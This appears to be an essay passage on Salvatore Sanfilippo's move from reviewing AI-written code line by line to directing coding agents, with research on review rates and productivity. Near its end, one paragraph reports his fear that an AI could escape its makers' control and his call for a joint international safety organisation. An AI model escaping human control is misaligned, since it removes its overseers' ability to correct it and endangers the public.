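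He supported this with four tasks that he had finished in hours instead of weeks, mostly by prompting and looking at the code from time to time. One was on linenoise, his small library for editing lines in a terminal. He added support for UTF-8, the standard text encoding, and built a test framework around an emulated terminal that reports what each character cell displays. He had always wanted such a framework but couldn't justify the work for a side project. Another task was fixing Redis tests that failed only occasionally, because of timing problems and deadlocked connections. Claude Code ran for as long as it took to reproduce the failures, inspected the running processes and fixed the bugs.

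He also wanted a C library to run embedding models, which produce the lists of numbers that retrieval systems compare. Claude Code wrote one in 5 minutes. The 700-line library gave the same output as PyTorch but ran 15% slower. He also gave Claude Code the design document for changes he had recently made to the internals of Redis Streams, and it reproduced his work in about 20 minutes. He spent much of that time checking and approving commands.

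The Streams task is the most informative because he already had his own version to compare with the agent's. But the document contained the design, which he had always considered the human's job, and he did not say how closely the two versions matched.

Sanfilippo did not name the model that changed his mind. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that many people at the time regarded it as a step change for coding agents.

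Sanfilippo was not the first to switch, since Ronacher had been delegating to Claude Code since June 2025. Agents had not quite met his condition either. In *A new era for software testing*, written in June 2026, he said that AI-written code still fell short of the best hand-written software in structure and economy, though he thought it usually beat decent hand-written code if a programmer managed it well. He had accepted somewhat worse code than the best programmers write by hand in return for producing much more of it, which let him finish in a few weeks projects that might have taken many months.

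### Context in a file

Sanfilippo stopped copying code by hand but kept supplying context. In February 2026 he tested this approach with an emulator for the Z80, the processor in many home computers of the 1980s. Anthropic had recently asked Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler with almost no guidance, and Sanfilippo wondered why the company had not given the agent documentation for the compiler's target processor.

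He began by writing a file with the scope of the emulator and the rules for the agent, such as writing simple code, testing before every commit and keeping a progress log. The agent had to reread the file whenever the software compacted its context, because the rules might otherwise be lost. He used a first Claude Code session to collect documentation about the Z80 from the internet. He then deleted that session, so that no source code found during it could influence the result, and started a new one without internet access.

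In the second session, Claude Code worked for 20 to 30 minutes without further prompting and produced 1,200 lines of C that passed ZEXDOC and ZEXALL, two demanding Z80 test programs. Sanfilippo repeated the process for the ZX Spectrum, a computer built around the Z80, and had a working emulator in 10 minutes. Claude Code then got the timing of simulated cassette loading wrong. It couldn't easily see the screen border change as the data arrived, so it lacked the feedback a person would have had. He fixed this by telling it to restructure two functions.

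The file of rules and documents is clearly a version of the 2025 brain dump, written once so that an agent can reread it. Sanfilippo acknowledged that a proper test needed a second run without the documentation, which he hadn't had time to do. The experiment therefore shows that his method works with an agent, but not how much the documents contributed.

Sanfilippo calls this way of working "automatic programming". In a post of 31 January, he defined it as using AI to produce software that aims for high quality and strictly follows the producer's vision, which can range from the general design to exactly how to write one function. A vibe coder, by contrast, accepts whatever design the LLM produces first and at most reports what doesn't work. Sanfilippo was happy for people to vibe code, but he objected to hearing "Claude vibe coded this software for me" about programs that a person had directed.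 He considered the code he produced through automatic programming his own.

A Hacker News commenter called epolanski pointed out that vibe coding originally meant writing software without looking at the code. That definition covers a programmer who directs every design decision but never opens the files, whereas Sanfilippo's does not. The difference mattered little in January, when Sanfilippo still inspected the code occasionally, but much more by the summer.

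### Four months on the Redis array

He was much stricter with Redis. In the first days of January he had started work on a new data type, the array, which stores values at numbered positions. *Diving deep into Redis's new array data type* (Ferreira, 2026) gives the example of a network switch on which port 47 must keep its number even if most other ports are unused.

Sanfilippo spent the first month only on the specification. He wrote by hand for days, then debated the design with Opus and later with GPT 5.3 through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the second month he had AI write the code while he constantly reviewed it, and realised he had chosen the wrong structure.

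The array divides its positions into groups of 4,096. A directory holds an 8-byte pointer for each group, including the empty ones. Sanfilippo wanted users to be able to store a single value at position 293,842,948,324. By our calculation, a flat directory would need about 71.7 million pointers to reach that position, using 574 megabytes to store one short word. So he added a third level for large arrays, which splits the directory into blocks of 2,048 pointers and creates only the blocks that hold data. The same value now needs little more than one block of about 16 kilobytes. He wrote that he went "the extra mile" because he had AI.

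Once the code worked and had passed extensive tests, he read all of it line by line. He found many small inefficiencies and design errors, and rewrote many modules, partly by hand and partly with AI. In the third month he stress-tested the result. While trying out uses for the array, he began storing text files in it and decided that it needed a search command, ARGREP. He used an existing library, TRE, for the command, and made the library faster and more secure with GPT's help.

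Sanfilippo's array type, which shipped in Redis 8.8, took four months. He thought he could probably have built one in the same time without LLMs, but AI made it practical to do more in that time, including tiring extras such as support for 32-bit machines. He concluded that high-quality system programming still required him to be "fully involved".

Some readers worried about the people who had to review so much work at once. On Hacker News, tibbar counted 22,000 lines and called the prospect of reviewing them a nightmare. Sanfilippo replied that the code was about 5,000 lines and the rest was mostly tests, command descriptions and the TRE library. The two main files had 4,075 lines, or about 33 per day of the project.

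Another criticism was that AI had made it too easy to add features. *Redis and the Cost of Ambition* (2026), on Charles Leifer's blog, accepts the patch as a good example of AI helping a talented engineer, but describes it as part of a long accumulation of features in a database that people had liked for its simplicity. Leifer points out that Redis already had several types that could sometimes serve as arrays. Sanfilippo had replied to a similar objection on Hacker News that sorted sets, the nearest alternative, waste memory and can't match an array for range queries. His technical answer is good, but it doesn't settle whether enough users need the new type.

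### Agents as testers

Sanfilippo read the code after its tests had passed and found inefficiencies they had missed. In June he described a way to find problems that ordinary tests overlook. He writes a file that tells an agent to act as a quality-assurance engineer for a new release. The agent first reads the changes since the last version and works out what they could have broken, then goes through a list of manual checks with those changes in mind.

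He used this for DwarfStar, the engine for running LLMs that he had built in a week in May. The agent connects to two MacBooks, runs a model across both and checks that its output is coherent. It also checks for loss of speed, without him having to keep updating a target figure in the instructions. For the Redis array, he had an agent build a large application, set it up with replication and storage on disk as in production, and simulate days of use by many people. An agent can also look for features that users would find surprising or poorly documented.

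Sanfilippo thought such testing might "partially compensate" for the lower quality of code that AI produces at high speed. He did not report how many bugs the testing found, so its value compared with his own review is unknown.

### "Control the ideas, not the code"

By May, Sanfilippo had some projects where he mostly didn't look at the code, though he wrote on Hacker News that this was "not for Redis, not yet at least". On 13 July, he turned this into general advice in "Control the ideas, not the code", arguing that many programmers now achieve less than they could because they read what the AI writes.

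He gave three reasons. AI can produce more code than anyone can review, perhaps 5,000 lines a day. LLMs write small pieces of code well but are weaker on large ideas, so he prefers to ask the model how a part works and judge whether the design is right. And a working day has only eight hours, which he would rather spend on testing, new ideas and the product's direction.

Matteo Collina, a JavaScript developer, asked Sanfilippo whether he hadn't said that he checked all the AI-generated code for Redis. Sanfilippo answered that he did, but now believed it to be "mostly pointless". He had begun to think so with GPT 5.5, and felt it more strongly with the newer Fable and GPT 5.6 Sol. He kept checking it out of respect for Redis users, many of whom still open the files and change them by hand. His objections to the AI's code were mostly matters of taste, and he could find far worse code in files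 that other contributors had written.

If he were free to choose, Sanfilippo would use the time to have LLMs write a *DESIGN.md* file that explains each data structure in plain language, including its ideas and implementation tricks. A programmer who wanted to change sorted sets would first read the design to form the right mental model, then direct an agent.

His one doubt was about young programmers who don't yet have the experience to build such a model. He thought they should learn to write programs, but that reviewing an LLM's output might be a poor way to learn. He thought they would learn more by building a small interpreter, a database or a hash table.

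Sanfilippo's experience with the array project doesn't fit this advice well. Two months earlier, he had reported that reading every line exposed design errors in code that worked and had passed its tests. His argument about volume hardly applies there, since 33 lines a day is easy to read. On Hacker News, Willison estimated that he could productively review a couple of thousand lines a day. At that rate, the array's two main files would take about two days to read.

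However, the most serious flaw Sanfilippo described was the flat directory, which he found by thinking about what users would want to store. That supports his view that ideas matter most. He also had newer models by July. He predicted that they would find more errors in his sorted-set changes than he would, but did not publish a comparison.

Several programmers argue that people should review the code they ship because they are responsible for it. On his blog, Adventures in Nodeland, Collina writes that the human in the loop "isn't a limitation", because his name is on the code he ships and he cannot outsource his judgement. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, writes in *A human in control* (2026) that curl's developers use AI but don't hand responsibility to machines. Sanfilippo also takes responsibility for his software, so the disagreement is about whether he can do that without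 reading the code.

Diomidis Spinellis gives a reason to doubt it in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*. Programmers working without AI have to understand unfamiliar code to make a non-trivial change successfully, but an AI-generated change can pass the automatic tests without anyone having understood it. A *DESIGN.md* file would restore some of that understanding, but if an LLM writes the file and nobody reads the code, nobody will notice where the two differ. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Cal Newport quotes an engineer whose features, built with Claude Code, had twice crashed his company's product because of bugs that were hard to spot in reasonable-looking code. This is one person's account, but a good design document would not reveal that kind of error.

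Sanfilippo's evidence comes mainly from DwarfStar. He wrote that he had implemented two models there "in a completely automated way", and that other programs he compared it with sometimes contained more errors. Both models had needed a lot of steering. On 22 July he reported that GPT 5.6 Sol had added a third model in about two hours. He credited both the better coding model and the existing code, which gave the agent good examples to follow. But DwarfStar was only two months old, and its correctness can be checked against other programs that run the same models. Addy Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026) makes a related distinction between the problems of a solo developer with no users and those of a team with a ten-year-old application.

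| | July 2025 | Redis in 2026 | Other projects in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the code | Sanfilippo, with parts by an LLM | Mostly agents, with some rewriting by hand | Agents |
| Who reads it | Sanfilippo, as he moves it | Sanfilippo, line by line | Mostly nobody |
| What the human supplies | Pasted code, documents and a brain dump | A long specification and corrections | Design, rules, documents and steering |
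| How he checks quality | Reading, tests and LLM reviews | Reading, tests, LLM reviews and agent-run testing | Questions about the design, tests and comparison with other programs |

In 2025 Sanfilippo kept control to protect the quality of the code and the programmer's understanding of it. He also feared dangerous AI, but wrote about that separately. In his December 2025 post he called avoiding extinction the fundamental challenge in AI for the next 20 years. On 28 July 2026 he argued that the first serious accident would probably happen inside a leading AI company, while it was testing a new model or through misuse by someone with access. He feared most that a few individuals would cause a catastrophe, for example with a virus, or that an AI would escape its makers' control. He called for a joint safety organisation with experts from around the world, because he didn't think a single company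 should judge whether its own model is safe.

### More code, fewer readers

He and colleagues studied a software company where many people were making the choice Sanfilippo recommends. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests (sets of changes accepted into the code) per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, they compared developers' output with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues whose use of AI had not changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

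People could not review all this the way they had before. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed therefore rose roughly ninefold (our calculation). The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

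Quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly, and developers did not follow AI-written changes with bug fixes more often than with new features. This supports Sanfilippo's claim that much human review adds little. But the researchers warn that these measures miss many defects, service failures and later maintenance problems, and people still reviewed two thirds of the changes. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Redis, which dates from 2009, is closer to the older group.

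Pull requests are only an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers, matching each with a similar developer from a year earlier. Autocomplete and the two kinds of coding agent together raised commits, or recorded changes, by 180%, but the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%.

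Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by human bottlenecks. They model each stage of production as a combination of the output of the previous stage, *X*, and human effort, *H*, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. For a single stage with equal weights, this gives

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *X* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. Raising *X* to 2.8, equivalent to 180% more commits, raises *Y* to 1.24. Unlimited code would raise *Y* only to 1.26 unless people also did more (our calculation).

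Following Sanfilippo's advice to stop reading code would save human effort at one of these stages. It would not shorten specification work, such as the month he spent specifying the array, or create demand for the result. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps in four large app marketplaces had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased. They could not tell whether the additional apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet.
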